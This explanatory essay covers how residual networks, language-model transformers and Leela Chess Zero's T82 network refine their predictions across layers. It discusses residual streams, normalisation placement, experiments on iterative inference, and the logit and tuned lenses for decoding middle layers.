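# How transformers and game-playing networks refine their outputs from layer to layer

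## Layers, residual streams and the two kinds of network compared

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer takes a set of vectors, changes them and passes them on, and after the last layer an output stage turns the vectors into an answer. Large language models are transformers, and so are the newer networks of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine whose developers switched to this design in 2022.

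The vectors have the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can feed those from a middle layer straight to the output stage and see which word or chess move the network would produce. The output often changes from layer to layer. This is commonly described as iterative refinement, meaning that successive layers improve one estimate rather than build wholly new representations. How well that description fits, and whether it fits chess and language networks equally, depends on details of how they work.

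### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input comes in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words for a language model and squares of the board for Leela. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the Leela network that researchers have studied most). The layers then process these vectors.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens and uses them to mix information from those tokens into one output vector. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward sublayer is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

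Neither sublayer replaces the vector it works on. It adds its output to that vector, a design that transformers took over from the residual networks of computer vision. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives the rule in its simplest form:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F(h_l)$ is what the layer computes from it. (Because of attention, $F$ also depends on the other tokens' vectors, so it is easiest to think of $h_l$ as all of them stacked together.) Applying the rule again and again gives a plain sum:

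$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

The running total is the residual stream. Each layer takes the total so far as its input and adds one more term. The formula doesn't require each new term to bring the total closer to the right answer. A layer could instead cancel what an earlier layer added, or store something that only a later layer uses.

At the end, an output head converts the stream into one number per possible answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

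$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If two options have logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%, and logits of 102 and 100 would give the same result.

### Where the normalisation sits

The sum above leaves out one operation. Transformers keep their numbers in a manageable range with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Designers can put this step in one of two places. Writing $S$ for a sublayer and LN for the normalisation:

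$$\text{Pre-LN:}\quad h' = h + S(\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

$$\text{Post-LN:}\quad h' = \mathrm{LN}(h + S(h))$$

The original transformer of 2017 used Post-LN. Most large language models since then have used Pre-LN, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) names GPT-3 and PaLM as examples. Leela's developers compared the two and kept Post-LN because it performed better.

The placement of normalisation changes what a layer's "contribution" is. In a Pre-LN network, normalisation applies only to the copy of the stream that goes into the sublayer. The stream itself stays a plain sum, which one last normalisation rescales before the output head. In a Post-LN network, normalisation acts on the stream itself, so each normalisation rescales everything added before it. Leela's 15 layers contain 30 of these normalisations.

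Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that the final vector of a Post-LN network is still a sum of terms from each layer. Each term is multiplied by a factor computed from the learned scales and the standard deviations of the normalisations that follow it. The standard deviations depend on the input, so the weight of an early layer in the final sum varies between chess positions.

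The two designs also differ in how large the stream gets. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the hidden states of Pre-LN networks can grow exponentially over the layers. An addition of fixed size then turns the stream less and less as depth increases. Post-LN resets the scale after every sublayer. Leela uses a variant called DeepNorm, which multiplies the old stream by a constant before the addition:

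$$h' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h + S(h)), \qquad \alpha = (2N)^{1/4}$$

For $N = 15$ layers, $\alpha$ is about 2.34, so the existing stream is weighted more than twice as heavily relative to the sublayer's output as in ordinary Post-LN. The constant is meant to stabilize training, but it also limits how far one sublayer can move the stream.

### A language model and a chess network

The Leela network, T82-768x15x24h, has a residual stream of width 768, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer.

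| | Typical language model | Leela's T82 network |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Words or parts of words | The 64 squares |
| Attention | From each token to itself and earlier tokens | From every square to every square |
| Possible answers | Tens of thousands of tokens | The legal moves, usually a few dozen |
| Vectors behind the answer | The one at the last token | All 64 |
| Normalisation | Mostly Pre-LN | Post-LN with DeepNorm |

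A language model works from left to right. Its final vector at each token gives a probability distribution over the next token. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again, so a paragraph takes hundreds of forward passes. During training, the correct answer is the token that came next in some human text, even where many others would have done as well.

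Leela's network chooses a whole move in one pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose T82 because it was the strongest officially supported Leela model when they began, and Sandmann and colleagues also used it. T82 is no longer Leela's top network, and Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists a larger relative, BT4, as the one that now plays in engine competitions. Jenner and colleagues give T82's size as 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million, but the difference doesn't affect what follows. Either way, T82 is about as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and far smaller than current language models.

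Because all squares can attend to one another, the transformer can move information across the board in fewer layers. Leela's older networks were convolutional, and each step passed information only between adjacent squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needed at least seven steps to reach a1. In the transformer, one attention sublayer can carry it there. An extra module, which the developers call smolgen, computes additional attention scores from a compressed summary of the whole board, so that the links between squares can depend on the type of position. The feed-forward sublayers are small, widening the vector from 768 numbers to 1,024, whereas language models commonly widen it fourfold.

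The input for each square records which piece stands there now and in the seven preceding positions, along with castling rights and a few other facts. It also includes a fixed code for the squares that some piece could reach from there on an empty board. The network always gets the board from the point of view of the player to move. A learned transformation then processes each square separately before layer 0, which is more processing than a typical language model's embedding table provides.

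The seven earlier positions complicate experiments that alter the board, because the altered position has no history. Jenner and colleagues tried feeding in blanks or invented histories. The output mostly stayed the same, but in some positions it changed a lot for reasons they could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned a version to use only the current position and found it equally strong. Sandmann and colleagues use the original network for most of their work, so the two groups' results come from very similar but not identical networks.

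After layer 14, the last, three output heads share the stream. The policy head produces the policy, a probability distribution over legal moves. For every square it computes one vector for the square as a starting point and another for the square as a destination. The logit for a move from square $s$ to square $t$ is the product of the two:

$$z_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot b_t$$

This gives a 64 by 64 grid of logits. The program discards the illegal moves and applies softmax to the rest, with some extra computation for pawn promotion. A move's logit depends on the final vectors of just two squares, so Jenner and colleagues looked for information about a move on the squares it involves. The value head estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and a third, minor head estimates how many moves remain in the game.

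### What the chess network learns to predict

Leela Chess Zero is a recreation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and follows its recipe for training. The engine plays games against itself, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, starting from the current position, and the network guides its growth. At each position already in the tree, the search gives every legal move $a$ a score and follows the move with the highest:

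$$\text{score}_a = q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}$$

Here $q_a$ is the average result the search has found so far after the move, $p_a$ is the probability that the policy head gives the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $n$ is the total of those counts over all moves from the position, and $c$ sets the balance between the average result and the bonus. If the search has visited two moves equally often, a move with a policy probability of 60% gets twelve times the bonus of one with 5%. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it more, so a move that looked good at first but leads to bad results loses its lead.

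When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network on it once. The policy head gives probabilities for the next moves. The value head estimates the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The search carries this estimate back up the path and includes it in the averages, flipping its sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. The search scores checkmates and draws by rule exactly, without an estimate. After hundreds of rounds, most visits have gone to moves whose average values stayed high.

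Those visit counts are what the policy head learns. Suppose a search makes 600 visits, 480 of them to one move, 90 to a second and 30 to a third. The target is then 80%, 15% and 5%, and training minimises the cross-entropy between target and policy:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_a \text{target}(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

The value head learns to predict the result of the game. A language model is trained with the same loss, using a target that puts all the probability on the token that appeared in the text. Jenner and colleagues report that T82's developers trained it on an earlier model's searches rather than on games it played itself, which leaves the objective much the same.

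One forward pass thus has to approximate the result of a search that used hundreds of them. The network could match this target, which already reflects looking ahead, through good rules of thumb, some internal look-ahead, or a mixture of the two.

A program can choose a move from the network without search in two ways. It can play the policy's top choice, which takes a single pass, or it can run the value head on the position after each legal move and pick the move with the best result. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a larger Leela network and found that the second was stronger, with a rating of 2466 against 2374, but took about twenty times the computation. Research on the layers mostly concerns the policy. From here on, "Leela" means the network alone, run in one pass without search, unless search is mentioned.

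### Ratings and puzzles

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points higher about 91%. Monroe and colleagues put the human range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.

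A rating is meaningful only within the pool of opponents that produced it. According to Jenner and colleagues, a bot playing from the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached more than 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess, a free chess site. Sandmann and colleagues put T82's policy on the same site and got 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, though their bot chose its first five moves partly at random. According to Leela Chess Zero's FAQ, self-play, in which versions of one program play each other, tends to exaggerate gains compared with games against other engines. Differences between layers of a single network, measured in one tournament, are safer to interpret than the absolute ratings.

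Puzzles are a narrower test, and Lichess publishes a large collection of them. Each is a position from a real game in which the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and it comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. They count each player's turn separately and call these the first, second and third moves, though chess players would call it a mate in two. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the policy's top choice matches all the player's moves in the line, or if it leads to checkmate. Researchers can therefore check each layer against a known right answer, even when the full network gets the puzzle wrong.

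## What "iterative refinement" can mean

The idea that layers refine a single estimate is older than the transformer. It began with residual networks, which are image classifiers built from blocks that add their output to their input, as transformer sublayers do.

Many researchers at the time thought of depth as a hierarchy, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before: edges, then shapes, then objects. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed to results that were hard to reconcile with this view. Deleting any layer from VGG, a classifier without residual connections, raised its error to around 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing would give the same error. Deleting a block from a residual network usually did little harm, and shuffling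 the blocks of a 110-layer one raised its error only gradually. If every block built new features for the next, both changes should have made the network fail.

Their explanation was that blocks form groups, called stages, and that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others improve it. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value towards which it converges, the proposal is that

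$$\mathbb{E}_x[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

where the average runs over inputs $x$. An early estimate can be far off for any one image, but the errors cancel over many images. Deleting a block then leaves the next one with a slightly worse estimate of the same features, and it can still do its work.

Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network with four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the blocks underestimated the final values. They also reproduced pictures of what one filter responded to in three successive blocks. Of the nine image patches that activated it most in the first block, three showed light sources and six showed bright reflections. In the later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to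 the same kind of feature.

The numerical test is fairly weak, because a block that swapped a feature for an unrelated one with the same average would also pass it. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the shrinking spread. But nobody can observe $A_i$ directly. If the stage's last output is used instead, the spread would shrink even if the blocks made random changes, because the distance between a random walk and its endpoint also falls as the walk nears its end.

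Applying Greff and colleagues' account to transformers raises another problem. In their account, the level of representation changes between stages, where the network changes the size of its vectors, but a transformer's vectors stay the same size throughout. Taken literally, the account implies that a whole transformer is one stage that refines one set of features from the first layer to the last, which is a much stronger claim than the original.

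### Updates as steps down the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a more exact form. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ be the loss the network would have if its classifier read the hidden state $h_j$ directly, without the remaining blocks. The last block adds $F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$ to its input, so the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}\big(h_{L-1} + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})\big)$$

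The gradient $g_j = \partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)/\partial h_j$ is a vector that gives, for every entry of $h_j$, how fast the loss rises as that entry rises. A Taylor expansion uses this slope to estimate the loss a short distance away:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}) \cdot g_{L-1} + O\big(\|F_{L-1}\|^2\big)$$

The same step works for $\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})$, then for $\mathcal{L}(h_{L-2})$, and so on back to any earlier block $i$:

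$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} \Big[ F_j(h_j) \cdot g_j + O\big(\|F_j\|^2\big) \Big]$$

Training lowers the left side. If the updates are small, the squared terms hardly matter, so one way to lower the loss is to make the products $F_j(h_j) \cdot g_j$ negative. A product is negative when the update lies within 90 degrees of the downhill direction, $-g_j$. Training should therefore tend to produce blocks that move the hidden state downhill.

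This resembles gradient descent, the method that trains the weights, except that here the hidden state changes while the weights stay fixed. The network doesn't have the correct label during a forward pass, so it can't compute the gradient. Its blocks can only have learned directions that usually lower the loss for inputs of a given kind. The argument also concerns the blocks' combined effect, so one block could raise the loss if that allowed a later block to lower it by more.

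An example with two options shows why the updates have to be small. If their logits are equal, each option has a probability of 50%. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$, and its gradient with respect to the correct option's logit is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$.

| Rise in the correct logit | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −0.675 |

For the small update, the slope gives nearly the right answer. For the large one, it predicts a loss of about −1.3, but the loss can't fall below zero. The first-order formula assumes a constant slope, while the actual slope flattens as the correct option's probability approaches 100%. Adding the next term of the expansion doesn't help, because that term is +2.0 and brings the predicted change in loss to zero.

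The derivation extends to transformers, although in a Post-LN network such as Leela's the update must include the effect of normalising the stream.

### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks of different designs and tested whether each block's update points in a direction that lowers the loss. They measured the cosine between the block's output and the gradient of the loss. The cosine is −1 when the update points directly against the gradient, 0 when it is perpendicular and +1 when it points along the gradient. The average cosine over images was negative at every block, and in the two deeper designs it was more negative in the later blocks.

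The downhill tendency was slight, however. For the last block of ResNet-110, which has 54 blocks in three stages, the reported cosine between the update and the gradient is around −0.1. That is an angle of about 96 degrees, so the update is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and only about 1% of its squared length lies along it. Random updates would have an average cosine of zero, so the network does tend to move downhill.

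The size of the updates varied more between designs. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the hidden state heavily. The first block's output was up to twice as large as its input, and this ratio fell steadily with depth. Removing one of these early blocks from the trained network ruined its accuracy, while removing most later ones had almost no effect. In ResNet-110 and a wider network, no single block mattered as much. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute this to the extra convolution layers between those networks' stages, which can change the representation instead of the blocks.

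They then looked at which images the last five blocks of ResNet-110 affected. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The next block corrected many of these, but the loss rose on images the network already had right. The overall loss on the training images fell at each of the five blocks, while the loss on the test images rose after the last one.

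If later blocks all perform the same refinement, one block applied repeatedly should be able to replace several. Repeatedly applying the last block of ResNet-110 made the activations explode until the researchers scaled down its output. With the scaling, 20 extra applications raised accuracy on the borderline test images from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images out of an average of 51. Training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, while test loss rose.

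The researchers also trained networks that shared weights from the start. The fifth and later blocks in each stage used a single set of weights, which cut the number of parameters to about a third. The first version did worse on validation images than an ordinary 38-layer network with as many parameters. Repeating the same operation had made activations and gradients explode before training began. To fix this, the researchers gave each repetition its own batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch of images, and set its initial scale to 0.1.

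The repaired network had a test error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the full ResNet-110 with separate weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did slightly worse than the 38-layer network. Layers could therefore share weights, but separate weights gave somewhat better accuracy. Even the repaired network did not repeat exactly the same operation, because the normalisation differed at each step.

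Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early blocks of a residual network mainly learn representations, making large changes that the rest of the network depends on, while later blocks mainly refine. Greff and colleagues had placed the division between these two kinds of work at the transitions between stages. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' account, the division can also fall within a stage, which matters for transformers because they have no such transitions.

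### Four claims under one name

These experiments tested several different things, and "iterative refinement" can refer to any of them.

| Claim | What it means | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Falling loss | The answer gets better from layer to layer | Loss of each intermediate prediction |
| Downhill updates | Each update points down the loss gradient | Cosine between update and gradient |
| Approach to the final output | The output distribution gets closer to the last layer's | Distance or rank correlation between the two |
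| Repetition | The layers carry out the same operation | Effect of sharing, swapping or repeating layers |

Jastrzębski and colleagues use "iterative inference" to mean the claim about downhill updates. Each claim can hold without the others, though people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

A downhill update can raise the loss if it is too long. Suppose Leela's training target gives one move 60% and another 40%, and the network's logits for them are equal. The gradient on the first move's logit is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so raising that logit is a step downhill. But raising it by 4 overshoots the target, giving the move a probability of 98% and increasing the loss from 0.69 to 1.62.

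Loss can also fall while the order of the options moves away from the final one. Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree. It takes every pair of options and checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Now take a position with three moves, of which A is correct, and compare two earlier layers with the final policy:

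| | A | B | C | Loss | Tau with final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 1/3 |
| Later layer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | −1/3 |
| Final policy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |

The earlier layer's order (B, A, C) disagrees with the final order (A, B, C) on one pair out of three, so tau is $(2-1)/3$. The later layer's order (C, A, B) disagrees on two pairs, so tau falls to $(1-2)/3$. The loss still falls throughout because it depends only on A's probability, not on how the other moves are ordered.

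Tau ignores how large the probabilities are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between distributions, takes them into account. The divergence from the final policy is 0.84 for the earlier layer and 0.72 for the later one, so by this measure the later layer is slightly closer to the final policy, even though its order is worse. But a falling loss still doesn't imply that a layer is closer to the final policy. If the later layer had given A 0.21, B 0.01 and C 0.78, the loss would still have fallen, to 1.56, but the divergence would have risen to 1.34.

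In real chess positions, tau also gives a lot of weight to bad moves. A position with 30 legal moves has 435 pairs of moves, and only 29 of them include the best move. Tau can therefore be low because the network reshuffles moves it would never play, and it can stay high even when the top two moves swap.

How much the loss constrains the output depends on the target. When the target is a single right answer, as in a chess puzzle or ordinary language-model training, the loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Leela's training target instead spreads probability over several moves. If the final policy matched that target exactly, the training loss and the divergence from the final policy would differ only by a constant, so they would always fall together, though tau could still drop.

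The output can also get closer to the final layer's output while the loss rises. This happens whenever the final answer is wrong and an earlier layer had a better one.

### Approaching an answer and repeating an operation

Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, tested separately whether networks approach their output gradually and whether they repeat the same computation. They trained six copies of ResNet-101, another residual network, on CIFAR-10. When they skipped the remaining blocks of a stage and passed an early estimate on, the error fell smoothly with each block they kept. Removing any block except the first made almost no difference. In these tests, the networks behaved like an iterative method, which repeats one step to improve a guess until it settles.

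The resemblance ended when Lippl and colleagues applied the last block of each stage up to 16 more times. A method that has settled on an answer should stay near it, but accuracy fell in every stage. Their explanation is that the network moves towards its final estimate at a steady rate and overshoots it if the steps continue.

*Residual Alignment* (2024) found a geometry that fits this explanation. In residual networks that generalise well, the successive hidden states for an input are equally spaced along a straight line, and the directions in which the blocks respond most strongly line up across depth. Neighbouring blocks thus do similar things, but because the steps stay equal, they don't converge on an end point.

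Lippl and colleagues also tried to make the networks properly iterative, either by pushing the blocks towards shared weights or by limiting how strongly each block could respond to changes in its input, so that applying it repeatedly would converge. Both methods generally raised the error. Lippl and colleagues suggest that such networks may instead run a sequence of operations that lead smoothly to the final estimate, and that "iterative refinement" may be the wrong name for this. They tested only image classification, so repetition could still help on tasks that need long calculation.

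The evidence for repetition is better in vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models and Leela. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the layers of these networks fall into a few groups with similar hidden states. Similar states don't prove that the layers compute the same function, so the researchers built substitute networks in which a few layers each run several times in a row. They trained each substitute to reproduce the original's hidden state at every layer, which is stricter than matching only its final outputs.

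For DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, a substitute with two distinct layers recovered 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and one with three recovered 98%. Both figures come from a linear classifier trained on each network's output. Replacing a layer of DINOv2 with another from the same group preserved its accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when the replacement came from a different group.

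This is evidence for repetition within a group of layers and against repetition across the whole network. It shows only that repeated layers can approximate the original network after training guided by the original's states. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) notes that the published substitutes keep several distinct layers and still fall short of the networks they copy, which leaves open whether a single layer could replace the whole network. Networks designed from the start to loop one layer are a separate case, because their repetition is built in.

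### Smooth averages made of abrupt cases

Researchers usually report results by layer as averages over many inputs, and an average can rise smoothly even if no single input changes smoothly. Suppose the answer to each input is wrong up to some layer $T$, and right from that layer on. The accuracy at layer $l$ is then the share of inputs that have already flipped:

$$\text{accuracy}(l) = P(T \le l)$$

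A network's average accuracy can rise steadily from layer to layer even if each individual answer goes from wrong to right at a single layer. For example, if a 15-layer network is tested on 1,500 chess puzzles and each layer corrects the answers to a different 100 of them, accuracy rises by about 6.7 percentage points per layer until it reaches 100%. For any given puzzle, the other 14 layers don't change whether the answer is correct.

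Psychologists have long known about this problem with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites a warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average curve. If people each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group will still appear to learn it gradually.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured something close to $T$ in image classifiers. At each layer, they classified an image by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states. They defined the image's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which all these guesses agree with the network's final answer. Some images settled at the input and others only at the end. Clear, typical images tended to settle early, and confusing or mislabelled ones late.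 Each image's depth was highly consistent between training runs, so differences in depth reflect the images more than chance.

Counting flips can mislead in the other direction, because the top choice always changes abruptly, even when the process behind it is gradual. If an option's logit lead over its only rival goes from −0.3 to −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 over four layers, its probability rises gradually from 43% to 57%, but the top choice flips once. Telling refinement from sudden decisions requires following the logits for individual inputs. Jastrzębski and colleagues' cosines also need to be checked input by input, because an average of −0.1 could mean a slight downhill tilt for every image, or a strong one for a few images and none for the rest.

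Sometimes the average itself jumps, because many inputs change at the same layer. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they used the model's own output head to score the answer labels. On a set of commonsense questions, a Qwen model's accuracy jumped from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25, and ended at 86%. The jump came at the same layer on all four question sets. A Llama model's accuracy rose less abruptly, from 24% to 63% at layer 18 and then more gradually to 80%.

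They define the decision layer as the one with the largest improvement in the final answer's average rank, so every model must have one. The evidence is that the jump is large and recurs at the same place, although each set contained only 100 questions. The jump was less sharp when they labelled the options with roman numerals instead of letters or ordinary numbers, so that layer may partly be converting an answer into its label. The model could have favoured the right option earlier, in a form the output head could not yet decode.

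## Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Any claim about a network's answer at a middle layer depends on a decoder, a rule that turns the layer's vectors into probabilities. Different decoders can lead to very different conclusions about the same network.

### The logit lens

The simplest decoder is the model's own output head. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output head to the vectors of every layer, and called the method the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

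$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LN}(h_l)\,W_U$$

Here LN is the model's last normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into one logit per token. Softmax then turns these logits into the intermediate prediction.

In a Pre-LN network, the logit lens gives the same result as setting every later sublayer's output to zero. Starting from $h_l$, the full network computes

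$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)\,W_U$$

If every $F_j$ is zero, the sum is zero and only the logit lens remains. The lens therefore shows what the network would output if its remaining layers added nothing.

Applying the output head to a middle layer can work because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a partial answer can keep the same form from one layer to the next. This isn't guaranteed, since a network could rotate its stream at one layer and reverse the rotation near the end. All the information would survive, but the output head would produce nonsense for the layers in between.

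The lens worked well on GPT-2, where the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. It did not work well on GPT-Neo, another family of open models. Nostalgebraist tried keeping the last layer and zeroing only the ones before it, which helped a little. In Belrose and colleagues' example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. For BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, the lens's top choice in more than half of the layers was often the input token, the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next token.

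Even when the lens gives sensible words, it can be biased, meaning that it makes the same error in every context. Suppose a model's later layers always add 3 to the logit of "the" because the word is so common. If "the" and the only other candidate have equal logits at a middle layer, the lens gives "the" a probability of 50%, while the full model gives it 95%.

Belrose and colleagues measured the bias by averaging each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the full model, and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages. At most layers of the same GPT-Neo model, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means the lens gives the tokens the model predicts one sixteenth of the probability the model does, on a geometric average. For comparison, the bias between two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, was 0.0068 bits.

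If someone updates their beliefs rationally, an observer can't predict which way the beliefs will move. But the lens's prediction in the example always moves towards "the", so part of the change between layers has nothing to do with the text.

Belrose and colleagues found two more reasons for the failures. First, a few entries of the hidden state can vary far more than the rest, and they are unevenly spread across the layers. In Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, two such entries first appear at layer 4. Second, the way the other entries vary together changes gradually with depth, and often sharply at the last layer. The output head is suited to the last layer's pattern, so it can decode earlier layers incorrectly. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers for similar reasons.

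### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to translate each layer's vectors into the form that the output head expects. Their tuned lens multiplies the vector by a learned matrix $A_l$ and adds a learned vector $b_l$ before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

A map of this form is called affine. The vector $b_l$ can supply the average contribution of the missing layers, which corrects a constant bias such as the one towards "the". The matrix $A_l$ can correct for the drift by rotating the stream and stretching or shrinking parts of it.

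Each layer gets its own map, and the model's weights stay fixed. Training minimises the divergence between the full model's output and the lens's:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}})\big]$$

Before training, $A_l$ leaves the vector unchanged and $b_l$ is zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total and takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. Belrose and colleagues use the model's output as the target, rather than the token that really came next, so that training doesn't push the map to learn more about language than the model has learned.

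In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss). A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chatbot that other researchers made by training LLaMA 13B further. These last two results suggest that the maps mostly correct for gradual changes in how the layers represent information.

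The choice of lens can reverse a finding. Baldock and colleagues found that when a classifier learns an image late in training, its prediction for that image also tends to settle in a later layer. Belrose and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia 12B on eleven language tasks. The correlation was positive on all eleven with the tuned lens but negative on two with the logit lens. On one of those two tasks, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

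### Does the tuned lens use what the model uses?

A trained decoder might rely on features that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing the hidden states.

The researchers first searched for the direction in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output. To measure a direction's effect, they set the state's component along it to its average over many texts, which erases the component's information about the particular text, and recorded how much the lens's output changed. They then looked for the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erased the same directions during a normal run of the model and measured the change in its final output.

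At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the directions that affected the lens least changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second experiment tested whether an intervention on the hidden state changes the lens's output and the model's final output in the same way. If it raises the lens's probability for "dog", it should also raise the model's final probability for "dog". At each layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia, the researchers took the ten directions that mattered most to a lens and replaced the part of the hidden state along those directions with the same part from another text. They compared the resulting changes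 in the two outputs' log probabilities using a measure similar to a cosine. The changes were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens and the model rely on many of the same features. They don't establish that the model has already reached the lens's prediction at that layer. A feature can matter to both because the later layers still use it to compute the answer, while the lens has learned to map it directly to the same answer.

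### What training can hide

Sandmann and colleagues point out that the tuned lens's training penalises any disagreement with the final output. This is a problem for research on answers that appear midway and then disappear, as in their "forgotten puzzles".

Suppose that in some recognisable type of chess position, a middle layer gives move A 80% and move B 20%, and the later layers always swap these probabilities. A decoder that showed the middle layer's probabilities accurately would have a divergence of 0.83 from the final policy. A decoder that learned to convert the features for A into a higher probability for B could reduce the divergence to zero. Training would favour the second decoder, and the lens would then show B as the leading move at a layer where A was still ahead.

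In practice the effect has limits, because one affine map has to serve all inputs at a layer and rare disagreements add little to the average loss. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples. With the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last, so the lens still showed a better answer that the final output had lost. The lens was trained on ordinary text, where such prompts are presumably rare. A tuned lens for Leela might likewise preserve some disagreements on unusual positions, but researchers would find it hard to tell how many it had removed.

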